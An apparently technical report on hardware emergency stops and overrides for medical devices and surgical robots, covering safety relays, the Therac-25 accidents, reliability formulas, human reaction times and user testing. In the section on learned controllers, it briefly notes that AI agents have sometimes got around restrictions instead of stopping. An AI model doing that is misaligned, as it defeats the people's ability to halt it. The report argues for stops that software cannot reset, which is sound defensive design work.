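The wires lead to a safety relay, which lets the arm run only while both contacts are closed. If only one contact opens, the relay still stops the arm and stays off until someone repairs the fault. A machine with many buttons and doors may instead use a safety controller, which does the same job with its own small program. *The Zwicky Transient Facility* (2020) describes one at an observatory where a robot arm changes the camera's filters. The safety controller monitors panic buttons around the dome and door switches, and it must close the safety inputs on the arm's own controller before the arm can run.

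The relay then removes the motor's turning force, either by opening two contactors in series or through the drive's "safe torque off" input. A brushless motor turns only while transistors in the drive switch the current from coil to coil in the right order. "Safe torque off" blocks the signals that switch these transistors, so one that fails "on" can make the motor twitch but not spin. A simple brushed motor, common in small pumps, can keep turning if its transistor fails this way, so it needs a contact that opens the circuit.

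If the arm needs to slow down along its path before it loses power, the relay can send the stop command immediately and cut the power through a delayed contact, perhaps half a second later. This cuts the power even if the drive has not responded.

An arm without motor force can sag, so its joints need spring-applied brakes, which an electromagnet holds open only while it has current.

Other devices need a different last step. On a syringe pump, cutting the motor's power is usually enough, because the screw behind the plunger does not turn by itself. A pump that squeezes a tube also needs a spring-loaded clamp, because gravity can empty the bag into the patient if the tube comes out of the pump. On a ventilator, a spring should open a valve to room air.

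A watchdog timer acts when the software freezes and nobody has pressed the emergency stop. The control program has to send the timer a pulse at short intervals, and if the pulses end, the timer stops the device through the same circuit. The program should send each pulse only after completing all its tasks. If a background timer in the computer sends the pulses instead, they can continue after the control program has hung.

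A watchdog detects a program that has stopped, but not one that is running and sending wrong commands. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) found this gap in RAVEN II, a research robot for remote surgery. A separate programmable controller applied the brakes when the watchdog signal ended, but no hardware checked the motor commands for unsafe values. The controller also had no feedback from the brakes, so it could not detect a brake that had failed to close. The surgeon's pedal signal reached the controller only through the main software, so lifting a foot off the pedal was not an override independent of that software.

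The last part is the switch for deliberately resetting the relay. The main computer should have no connection to this switch, because a program that can reset the relay can undo the stop.

Ge, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARTS*, built much of this path into a three-armed research robot. The supervisor's stop button acts through a safety relay on all three arm controllers, which stop the arms and hold them in place under power. A separate emergency stop on each arm's handheld control cuts that arm's power. The electrosurgical generator has its own switch, so a supervisor who sees the tool burning the wrong tissue has to stop the arms and switch off the generator separately.

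Researchers pressed the stop button ten times at each of four speeds. After the press, the tool travelled another 0.72 mm when moving at 10 mm per second, 1.46 mm at 20 mm per second and 7.76 mm at 100 mm per second. At the highest speed, that is far enough to cut through a blood vessel, even without counting how far the tool moves while a person reacts. Limiting the tool's speed therefore makes the stop button more useful.

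### Which parts may contain software

A designer can test whether an override is independent by checking that nothing the main computer sends, or fails to send, could keep the device running after someone presses the emergency stop.

| Part | Does it contain software? | When it still counts as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Button, wiring, contactors, brakes | No | When the main computer cannot hold them in the running position |
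| Safety relay | Sometimes, fixed at the factory | When the main computer cannot change or reset it |
| Safety controller or second processor | Yes | When it has its own program, power supply and means of stopping the motor |
| Motor drive with "safe torque off" | Yes, to control motion | When the stop input acts through a separate circuit in the drive |
| Arm controller that holds a position | Yes | When the fault is in the program that commands the arm, not in the arm controller |

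Ge and colleagues' stop button is therefore independent of the program that decides where the arms go, but not of the arm controllers. That dependence is hard to avoid when the safe state needs power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the same problem in a walking robot, whose safe state is to stand in balance because it would fall over without power. Devices like these need a second control that cuts the power, for use when the holding function has failed.

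An override can also keep a treatment available when the electronics fail. *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (2026) describes a unit between the surgeon's pedals and the electrosurgical generator that lets either the pedals or a program switch on the current. It has a hardware bypass, intended to keep the pedals working when the unit has no power. The developers tested the unit in several ways:

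- They pressed the pedals with the unit unpowered.
- They pressed one pedal while the program was applying the cutting current.
- They shut down the communication software during a command.
- They let the program stop renewing its command, which it normally did every 100 ms, without sending an "off" command.

Developers of other devices could run similar tests, since each one recreates a fault that an override has to survive.

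### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam, either magnets to spread out the electrons or the target and a filter for the X-rays. A third position held only a mirror, which staff used with a light to aim the machine before treatment. The main hazard was that the strong beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

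The computer on the earlier Therac-20 only made an existing machine more convenient to use. Separate circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other faults. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL used the computer to monitor the hardware and decided not to duplicate all the existing safety mechanisms. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

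A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The estimated overdoses were far larger:

| Date and place | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 rads, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | Died of cancer, but would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
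| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts and had a minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | Became paralysed in both legs and one arm, and died five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | 4,000 to 25,000 rads in later tests | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | Died in April from complications of the overdose |

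In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed changes that the operator made during that time. The machine moved the turntable to the electron position but kept other settings for X-rays. Leveson and Turner report that the patient received the overdose in less than a second.

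The machine then shut itself down and displayed "Malfunction 54". The beam had overwhelmed the radiation sensor, so the screen showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator was used to frequent harmless stops and pressed "P" to proceed. The patient was getting up to look for help when the machine fired again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

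A different error caused the 1987 accident in Yakima. During set-up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on with the mirror in place.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients on the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students were using it. A physicist there traced this to the way the students edited the settings. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because its hardware circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

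AECL was slow to restore the hardware protections it had left out of the Therac-25. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a faulty position switch and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant for the hospital recommended a separate turntable sensor, but AECL did not install one at the time. The clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. The final repairs included a turntable sensor, hardware interlocks and a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

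This is strong evidence for automatic hardware protection, but much weaker evidence for a button that a person presses. A typical Therac-25 treatment room already had emergency switches. In Tyler, the machine's own protection took about 0.3 seconds to stop the beam, which was too slow, and a person would have been slower. In Hamilton and the second Yakima accident, the machine ran for about five seconds before it paused, so a fast press might have reduced the dose. But the console showed no dose, so the operators had no reason to press anything.

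In three of the accidents, the operator restarted the machine after it had stopped itself. If the stop had stayed on until someone had examined the patient and the machine, it could have prevented the later doses. AECL's final repairs made the operator re-enter all the settings after any interruption related to the dose.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on software errors alone. AECL had also tested the software poorly and failed to follow up reports of injuries. The hardware was flawed too, because a single broken wire could give the computer an ambiguous turntable position. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) adds that relying on operators to detect errors and recover in time is unrealistic, particularly when the machine gives them no means of doing so. She reports that companies still often replace hardware backups with software, or put software in control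 of the backups that remain.

### Comparing four designs

The prices and weights in the table are rough estimates for catalogue parts and do not include engineering.

| Design | Faults it covers | Faults it misses | Added parts | Added weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software stop in the main computer | Wrong decisions by one program while the rest still works | A frozen computer, or an error in the stop program | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
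| Separate safety processor | A frozen main computer, and wrong commands that it can recognise | Errors in its own program, and loss of a shared power supply | A few dollars on a circuit board, or several hundred for a ready-made controller | A few grams to several hundred |
| Hard-wired stop | Any software fault that a person notices in time | Faults that nobody notices or that act too fast, and welded contacts | $200 to $600 for a button, relay and two contactors | About 1 kg |
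| Automatic hardware limit on force, dose or speed | Fast faults that push the limited quantity too high | Errors that stay within the limit | From under a dollar for a fuse to several hundred for a force sensor | A few grams to several hundred |

A software stop is still worth having because the main computer has information that a simple circuit lacks. For example, Ge and colleagues' robot has a program that calculates the position of every arm and holds them all if any two come within 20 mm of each other. A force limiter would act only after a collision.

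For a surgical robot, the best combination is usually a software stop for everyday problems, a hard-wired stop for software failures and a hardware limit for faults that happen too fast for a person to react. A hard-wired stop would cost less than half a percent of the roughly $137,000 spent on parts for Ge and colleagues' robot.

Engineering the stop normally costs more than its parts. The maker has to analyse how each part could fail, test the stop with deliberate faults, repeat the electrical safety tests and document everything. Suppose this work costs $150,000. It would add $300 to each of 500 surgical robots, but only $1.50 to each of 100,000 insulin pumps. However, each extra dollar of parts per pump would add $100,000 to the total, and the wearer has to carry any extra weight.

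### How often the override itself fails

Engineers call a hidden fault in a stop circuit, such as a welded contactor, a dangerous undetected failure. They usually measure the risk as the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the share of presses on which the stop would fail.

Two quantities determine the PFD of a single channel: the rate of dangerous undetected failures, λ, and the time between tests, τ. On average, a failure occurs halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval:

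PFD (one channel) = λτ / 2

An emergency stop with a failure rate of one per million hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours) would fail on about 0.44% of presses, or one in 230.

If either of two channels can stop the device, the stop function is lost only when both fail before the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the PFD for this arrangement in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, their teaching slides on a general standard for safety electronics. One channel fails while the other is already down at a rate of 2λ × λτ/2, or λ²τ. Both then stay down for an average of τ/3, so the PFD is (λτ)²/3. For the figures above, that is 0.0026%.

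In practice, some failures have a common cause, such as a fluid spill or a surge in a shared power supply. If β is their share of all failures, the formula given by exida, a safety consultancy, becomes:

PFD (two channels) = ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

With β at 5%, the stop fails on about 0.024% of presses, or one in 4,100. Independent failures contribute 0.0023% and common causes 0.0219%. The second channel makes the stop about 18 times less likely to fail, but common causes account for nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

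| Design | Share of presses that fail |
|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.44% |
| One channel, daily test | 0.0012% |
| Two channels, yearly test, 5% common cause | 0.024% |
| Two channels, yearly test, 10% common cause | 0.046% |
| Three channels, yearly test, 5% common cause | 0.011% |

The figure for three channels uses a correction from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, which halves the common cause term when any one of three channels is enough. A third identical channel therefore adds little protection. Making two channels different is usually better, for example by pairing a contactor with "safe torque off" and giving them separate cables and power supplies. The 5% is uncertain, and maintenance records from petroleum plants suggest that common cause failures are more frequent than many data sources assume.

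Testing more often improves reliability more than adding channels does. A single channel that staff test every day is about 20 times more reliable than two channels tested yearly. But if two contactors are in series, pressing the button to test them shows only that at least one opened. Each contactor needs a feedback contact that prevents a reset if the contactor has stayed closed.

These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, the channels are identical, repairs take almost no time and each test finds every hidden fault. The last assumption is optimistic. Yokogawa, a manufacturer of control systems, gives a formula for imperfect tests. If each test finds only 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden for a ten-year service life, the PFD rises to 0.83% for one channel and 0.046% for two. ISO/DTR 13849-3, a draft technical report, covers how to estimate the failure rate when the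 channels differ.

Testing the circuit would not reveal that staff have covered the button with a surgical drape. The formulas for probability of failure on demand (PFD) also leave out design and programming errors. Leveson argues that nobody can give a meaningful probability for a particular software flaw, so a manufacturer should not use a low PFD as evidence that the software is safe.

### What a learned controller changes

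A designer can list most of the ways a simple dosing formula might fail, such as a stuck sensor or a wrong unit. A learned controller that turns camera images into movements is much harder to analyse. It might fail only with a certain mixture of smoke, blood and glare that nobody thought to test. A limit outside the controller is more valuable here because it works even if nobody predicted the cause of the error.

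After the Therac-25 accidents, a consultant inspected the machine's code but could not gain high confidence in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy, partly because they were so complex. AECL therefore protected those two functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. A large neural network is harder to inspect than that code was.

*RoboAssist* (2026) applies limits of this kind to a humanoid robot that assists surgeons. A learned program generates the robot's movements, but a separate rule slows its walking as it approaches the surgeon's working area and stops it at the boundary. A supervisor can also issue a stop that overrides every other command until the supervisor receives an external recovery signal. But if all these functions run on one computer, a freeze could disable them together, so the robot would still need a hardware stop.

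Hardware limits do not catch every error. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026), a robot removed eight artificial tumours from gel models of kidneys, guided by a neural network that estimated each tumour's location. All 77 cuts left a margin around the tumour. In a patient, a cut into the tumour could have normal force and speed, so limits on either would not stop it, and it could go unnoticed until a laboratory examined the tissue hours or days later. With this robot, a person checks each new cutting plan instead.

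If makers use a second neural network as the safeguard and train both networks on similar images, both may misread the same scene, which is another common cause failure. A simple force or speed limit does not have this weakness.

AI agents working on computers have sometimes got around restrictions instead of stopping, but no such case is publicly known in a medical device. A stop circuit that the controller cannot change or reset would guard against this.

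### Wireless stops and cyberattacks

A wireless stop button cannot cut a current directly, and a radio "stop" message may never arrive. The handset should therefore send a "run" message many times a second, and the device should stop when these messages stop arriving. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a similar arrangement on a network, in which the robot comes to a standstill if it loses communication for longer than a set time.

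This delay adds to the stopping distance. If a robot waits 200 ms before stopping, a tool moving at 100 mm per second travels another 20 mm in that time. A shorter wait reduces this distance, but brief radio interference will cause more unnecessary stops.

*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remote-controlled robot with both wireless and wired stops. The wireless stop makes the arms hold their position and cuts power to the wheels, so people can push the robot away. A button on the robot cuts battery power to everything, including the control computer. This division would suit many medical robots, because a lost radio signal would only trigger a hold, and somebody beside the patient could still cut the power. A ventilator, however, should continue at fixed settings if it loses the signal.

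An attacker who takes over the main computer can block a software stop and change a dose limit stored in the computer's memory. A hard-wired stop has no network connection to attack, but anyone who can change a safety controller's program can disable it. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own code. A medical safety controller should therefore accept a new program only while someone holds a physical switch on the device, and should have no direct connection to the hospital network.

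Attackers could also misuse the override. A false stop signal could interrupt a patient's treatment, so a wireless stop needs to verify which handset sent each message and reject recorded copies of old messages.

### Devices too small for a second channel

An insulin pump worn on the skin has no room for a safety relay and two contactors. A small separate timer or second processor may fit, but it may have to share a battery or a chip with the main processor.

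Some small devices have a physical override that needs no extra parts. The wearer of an insulin pump can disconnect the tube or peel the pump off the skin, which stops delivery whatever the software is doing. This does not help someone who is asleep or confused by low glucose, so the pump also needs an automatic limit.

An insulin pump might deliver insulin in pulses of 0.05 units, with a separate circuit that counts the pulses and cuts the motor's power above a set number per hour. That limit is difficult to choose. If the wearer sometimes needs 10 units for a meal, the limit has to allow 200 pulses, and a faulty program could deliver the same 10 units at night. One solution is a low limit for automatic doses, which the wearer can raise for a short time only by pressing a button wired to the counting circuit.

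An implant leaves even fewer options, because nobody can unplug it or reach a button. Pacemakers commonly have a separate circuit that limits how fast they can pace the heart if the main electronics fail. In an implanted defibrillator, a designer could make the magnet control more independent of the firmware by wiring the magnetic sensor to block the shock circuit without going through the processor.

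## Checking that a person can stop the device in time

An independent hardware override does nothing until somebody uses it, and by then the device may already have injured the patient. The maker chose the safe state using an estimate of how long a person needs to respond, so it has to check that estimate with real users. IEC 60601-1 makes the same check necessary for any emergency stop it requires.

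According to RAPS's 2021 textbook *Software as a Medical Device*, a person can control a device only if they are aware of the situation, have enough time to intervene and have a mechanism for doing so. A well-wired button provides the mechanism, but the maker still has to show that users will be aware of the situation and have enough time to act.

### The five parts of the delay

The time between the start of a fault and the end of the hazard has five parts:

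- Noticing: the user sees, hears or feels that something is wrong.
- Deciding: the user concludes that the device has to stop.
- Reaching: a hand or foot travels to the control.
- Signal delay: the press passes through the relay or controller to the motor.
- Braking: the moving part slows to a standstill.

A better stop circuit shortens only the signal delay and the braking time. A continuous-activation pedal, which the surgeon must hold down to keep the device moving, removes most of the reaching time because the surgeon's foot is already on it and only has to lift. An automatic limit removes the time a person needs to notice, decide and reach, but it responds only to the quantity its sensor measures.

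### The equations in the standards

Annex BB of the surgical robot standard, IEC 80601-2-77, contains equations for "overall system stopping performance" and minimum distances. The IEC's free preview shows only the annex's title and its figure caption, "Relationship between t1 and t2". Both closely match the general clause of ISO 13855, a machinery standard on where to place safeguards, so the annex probably adapts that clause. A designer should confirm this in the full text and check the draft second edition that the IEC has circulated.

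The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 is available as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019). It splits the stopping time T into two parts:

T = t1 + t2

Here t1 is the longest time the safeguard takes to send its "off" signal after something triggers it, and t2 is the longest time the machine then takes to become harmless. The minimum distance S between the safeguard and the danger is:

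S = (K × T) + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, and C is how far a hand can get past the safeguard before triggering it. In one of the standard's examples, a light curtain responds in 0.03 seconds and the machine it guards stops 0.25 seconds later. With K at 1,600 mm per second and C at 128 mm, the curtain must be at least 576 mm from the danger. The 2024 edition keeps the same structure but replaces C with two separate distance terms, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*.

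A gap of half a metre is impractical at an operating table, where staff work right beside the arms. Limiting the arms' speed and force is usually a more realistic way to protect staff's hands.

To protect the patient, a designer can apply the formula to the tool's approach to the tissue. K becomes the speed of the tool, and S becomes the clearance it needs from anything it must not touch. But T starts only when something triggers the safeguard. A light curtain triggers automatically, whereas a stop button depends on a person, so the designer has to add the time that person takes to notice the problem, decide to act and reach the button. The standard's list of safeguards covers light curtains, pressure mats, two-hand controls and interlocked guards, but not emergency stop buttons.

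The standard's advice on measuring stopping time is also useful for medical devices. The tester should trigger the stop when it will take longest, usually at full speed, and allow for the tool's weight and the ageing of parts. The tester needs at least ten measurements. The designer then uses the longest measurement or the mean plus three standard deviations, whichever is greater, because about half of all stops would exceed the mean. For example, if ten stopping distances average 1.5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.25 mm, the designer uses 2.25 mm, unless one of the stops was longer.

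The standard lets the designer assume that the machine is moving at its programmed speed, but this simplification does not suit surgery. The standard allows it because a person is unlikely to reach into the danger zone just as the machine runs too fast, and it leaves cases where someone is already there to standards for particular machines. A patient on the operating table is always in the danger zone, so a single fault is enough to cause harm. The maker should therefore also measure stops from the highest speed that a fault could produce.

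### A worked example

Suppose that a robot's cutting tool starts moving in the wrong direction at 20 mm per second. The user takes 0.7 seconds to notice and decide and another 0.5 seconds to reach the button. The system takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and the tool travels 1 mm while braking. All these values are assumptions. The total distance is the speed multiplied by the time before braking starts, plus the braking distance:

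Button: 20 × (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1) + 1 = 27 mm

| Way of stopping | Time before braking starts | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | 1.3 seconds | 27 mm |
| Held pedal, released by the person watching | 0.8 seconds | 17 mm |
| Automatic force limit that detects in 0.01 seconds | 0.11 seconds | About 3 mm |

The distance for the force limit covers only movement after the force passes the limit. A tool moving through empty space meets no resistance, so it can travel much further than that before the force reaches the limit.

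With the button, the tool moves 24 of the 27 mm while the person is still responding. Brakes that stopped it in half the distance would save only half a millimetre.

Measurements from Ge and colleagues' research robot can replace the example's assumptions about the machine. At 20 mm per second, the robot's tool travelled 1.46 mm after the press, including the signal delay and braking, compared with the 3 mm allowed in the example. This reduces the total travel to about 25.5 mm for the button and 15.5 mm for the pedal. If a fault drove the same robot at 100 mm per second, the tool would travel about 128 mm before the button stopped it.

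The assumed human times are optimistic, because they describe somebody who is watching the tool and ready to act. Research on cars suggests that a supervisor can take longer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found a mean take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. If a surgeon took that long to press the button, the tool would travel 57 mm. Driving differs from surgery, so a maker should use this figure only as a reason to doubt a short assumed time, and then measure how long its own users take.

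The calculation can also set a speed limit. If the brakes slow the tool at a constant rate a, the distance at speed v is:

Distance = v × (time before braking) + v² / 2a

A tool that brakes from 20 mm per second to a stop in 1 mm decelerates at 200 mm per second squared. If the nearest blood vessel is 5 mm away, that tool can move at no more than about 3.8 mm per second with a button, or 6.1 mm per second with a held pedal. Many useful movements would be too slow at those speeds, and for those the maker needs an automatic boundary around the vessel.

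The pedal keeps its advantage only if the person holding it also sees the problem. Chinzei reports that the draft surgical robot standard let an assistant or nurse share in monitoring the movement and reacting, because the surgeon is watching the endoscope picture. If the surgeon holds the only pedal and the assistant's shouted warning adds a second, an arm moving at 20 mm per second travels 37 mm in total, further than it would if the assistant had a button within reach.

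For a drug pump, the overrun is measured as extra dose instead of distance. Suppose a pump that should deliver 5 mL an hour runs at 50 mL an hour for four minutes before a nurse stops it. The patient has received 3 mL too much, equal to 36 minutes of the intended treatment. The motor stops almost at once, so nearly all of the excess depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault and gets to the pump.

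### Why supervisors respond late

Automation changes the user's role from active to passive. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices lists several problems that can result, which affect different parts of the user's response.

Complacency means monitoring a device less often or less carefully because the operator strongly believes it is accurate. A complacent operator takes longer to notice a fault. An anaesthetist who has watched a closed-loop pump work well in 300 operations has little reason to look at it every minute in the next one.

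Automation bias is the tendency to believe information from an automated system without checking it. It can delay the decision to stop the device even after the user has seen a warning sign. For example, a nurse may see that a patient looks pale but trust the normal reading on the screen.

When a device consistently makes decisions and carries them out, its users can lose the ability to do both themselves, which is called skill degradation. A user whose skills have degraded may press the stop button in time but then manage the patient badly by hand.

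Complacency is hard to avoid because it grows with reliability. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a partly automated car that might drive 100,000 km before it has an accident. By then, the driver may trust it too much to take back control in time. A more reliable medical device has fewer emergencies, but its reliability can also make the supervisor less likely to catch those that still occur.

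An experiment on reading breast X-rays shows how strong automation bias can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 46%. Because the radiologists were judging images rather than stopping a moving device, these percentages do not transfer directly to a stop button.

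There is also some evidence that clinicians lose skills after working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The result is still a warning for hospitals that expect staff to take over from a device after years of relying on it.

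The RAPS textbook concludes that it is sometimes safer to take the human out of immediate control, citing a robot for eye surgery. People would supervise by reviewing the robot's performance afterwards. This is reasonable for errors that happen too fast for anyone to interrupt, a risk that Agler also lists, but it does not justify leaving out the stop button, because the same robot can also fail slowly, for example by drifting off target over several seconds.

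### The radiation alarm in Indiana, Pennsylvania

In November 1992, a patient died after staff at a cancer centre in Indiana, Pennsylvania, did not believe a correct radiation alarm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated the accident.

The patient, an elderly woman, was having high-dose-rate brachytherapy, in which a machine pushes a small, highly radioactive source on the end of a wire through thin tubes into the tumour. The source went into four of her five tubes normally, but the machine could not get it into the fifth, and the physician ended the treatment after several attempts. The wire had broken, leaving the source inside her.

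A radiation monitor on the wall of the treatment room was flashing its alarm. The physician and three technologists knew this but thought the monitor was faulty. The machine's console indicated "safe". Nobody checked the patient with the available portable radiation meter, which would have detected the source within seconds.

The patient returned to her nursing home with the source still in place. It stayed in her body for almost four days, until the tube came out, and she died the next day. The Commission estimated the dose at 1 cm from the source at 16,000 gray, compared with a prescribed total of 18 gray. The source also exposed more than 90 other people before radiation detectors at a waste company led to its discovery.

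The staff had two conflicting signals and believed the wrong one. This was partly automation bias, because they accepted the console's message without checking it, and partly distrust of the wall monitor. When a device gives many false alarms, people can learn to ignore a true one, as operators of the Therac-25 did after its frequent harmless stops.

An emergency stop button would not have saved this patient, because the machine had already wound back its wire and somebody had to remove the tube by hand. The staff needed a measurement that did not depend on the machine, and a rule to treat an alarm as real until somebody with a meter had shown otherwise. A test of the device would need to include a case where one display shows that all is well and another shows danger.

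### Adding the person to the reliability calculation

The failure rates calculated for stop circuits assume that somebody has pressed the button. To find how often the whole safeguard fails, the designer has to include the emergencies in which nobody presses it in time. If h is the share of emergencies in which the person fails to act in time, and p is the share of presses on which the hardware fails, then:

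Total failure = h + (1 − h) × p

The second term covers the cases where the person acts in time but the circuit does not work. Suppose people fail to press the stop in time in 10% of emergencies. A single channel with a yearly test fails on 0.44% of presses, so the total failure rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0044, or about 10.4%. Two channels fail on 0.024% of presses, which gives a total of about 10.0%. In 1,000 emergencies, the second channel would prevent about four failures, and about 100 would remain.

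The 10% is an assumption, and the value of the second channel depends heavily on it:

| Emergencies in which the person fails | Total failure, one channel | Total failure, two channels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.12% |

A second channel therefore helps most when people have a clear warning and plenty of time, as when an anaesthetist has several minutes to respond to a loud alarm. It helps very little with a surgical tool that can cut a vessel in half a second, because hardly anyone would press the button soon enough. When a sensor triggers the stop instead of a person, h drops out of the sum and the circuit's reliability has its full effect.

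An automatic limit on force or dose can reduce the total failure rate much more than a second channel behind the button can. If the limit handled 80% of emergencies and people still failed in 10% of the rest, the total with a single-channel button would fall from 10.4% to about 2.1%. People would probably fail more often than that, because faults that stay within the limits are also harder to see.

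The formula assumes that a hardware failure does not make the person more likely to fail. But one frozen computer can cause both failures if it handles the stop button and also leaves an old, reassuring picture on the screen. An alarm or display that works without the main computer can still alert the user when that computer freezes, just as separate wiring can still carry the stop signal.

### Testing with representative users

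If the instructions tell users to recognise a dangerous condition and intervene, the FDA recommends that the maker submit test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. The recommendation includes no time limit or pass rate, so the maker has to choose and justify both.

Testers can connect the real device to a computer model of a patient and cause dangerous faults without risk to anyone. The FDA warns that errors related to automation may not appear in a simulation, so some devices also need testing in actual use. Testers can't deliberately cause dangerous faults in a device that is treating a real patient, but they can record how staff respond to faults and fallbacks that occur on their own during a clinical study.

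A test of a stop control could follow these steps:

1. Set the time limit before the test, using the time in which the fault would harm the most vulnerable patient, minus a margin.
2. Recruit people who match the real users, including night staff, new staff and, for a home device, wearers and their families. Give them only the training that real users will get.
3. Recreate the place of use, with its noise, lighting, surgical drapes and other work.
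4. Let the device run normally for long enough that attention can drift, and do not tell participants when or whether a fault will come.
5. Introduce the fault. Some participants should get one with an alarm, and others one that the device does not detect.
6. Record when the fault began, when the participant first reacted, when they operated the control and when the hazard ended.
7. Continue until the participant has made the patient safe, since somebody who stops a device and then restarts it, as operators did with the Therac-25, has not controlled the risk.
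8. Ask participants afterwards what they noticed and how far they trusted the device, to find signs of complacency and automation bias.

Only the first surprise fault for each participant gives a realistic response time. After that, the participant expects another, so measuring ten realistic response times requires ten nurses.

The rule of the mean plus three standard deviations works better for brakes than for people, because human response times usually have a long tail of slow responses and some people never respond at all. The maker should report the slowest times and how many people missed the limit, counting anyone who never pressed the button as a failure instead of leaving them out of the average.

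Tests of how people use medical devices often have about 15 participants from each group of users. That is enough to find many design problems, such as a button hidden behind a drape, but not to detect rare failures reliably. If one user in ten would fail to stop the device, all 15 participants would still succeed in about 21% of tests (0.9^15).

The same calculation gives the number of participants needed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below h, the maker needs to test n participants and see no failures, where n is large enough that (1 − h)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

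| Failure rate the test can rule out | Participants needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| About 18% or more | 15 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

If one participant fails, the maker needs 46 instead of 29 to support the 10% figure.

A device should pass only if the test supports the success rate assumed in the maker's risk analysis. If the analysis assumes that users stop the device in time in 90% of emergencies, a test in which all 29 users succeed supports that rate, but 15 users are too few even if all of them succeed. If it assumes 99%, the maker would need to test about 300 people in each user group, which few companies could afford. A maker who needs a success rate that high should use an automatic limit for the fault and keep the button as a backup.

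The maker also has to count how often participants stop a device that is working properly. Very sensitive alarms can produce fast responses in a test but many unneeded stops in use, which can harm patients and teach staff to ignore the alarm. In a fair test, the maker therefore includes sessions with no fault and sets a limit on unneeded stops in advance.

When users fail the test, more training is the weakest remedy, because it does little to help them notice a problem sooner and its effect fades with time. The maker can usually gain more by slowing the device, moving the control to where the user's hand already is, or adding an automatic stop. The maker then has to repeat the test with new participants, because the original ones know what to expect.

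## Running the override in hospitals and at home

Pressing the stop is usually the shortest part of an emergency. Staff then have to restart the device or treat the patient without it, and with surgical robots, many of the reported difficulties arise then. Most of the evidence comes from surgeon-controlled da Vinci robots because few autonomous robots are in use, but staff stop, restart and remove both kinds in much the same way.

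### Placing and testing the controls

For every operation or shift, the team should name one person who is responsible for the stop and can reach it without stepping around equipment. In intensive care this is usually the patient's nurse, and a colleague has to take over during breaks. A surgical robot needs a second person who can stop it. *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* describes an emergency button on the surgeon's console. The assistant at the table, who can see the arms from outside the patient, also needs a button and should press it without asking first if an arm moves on its own.

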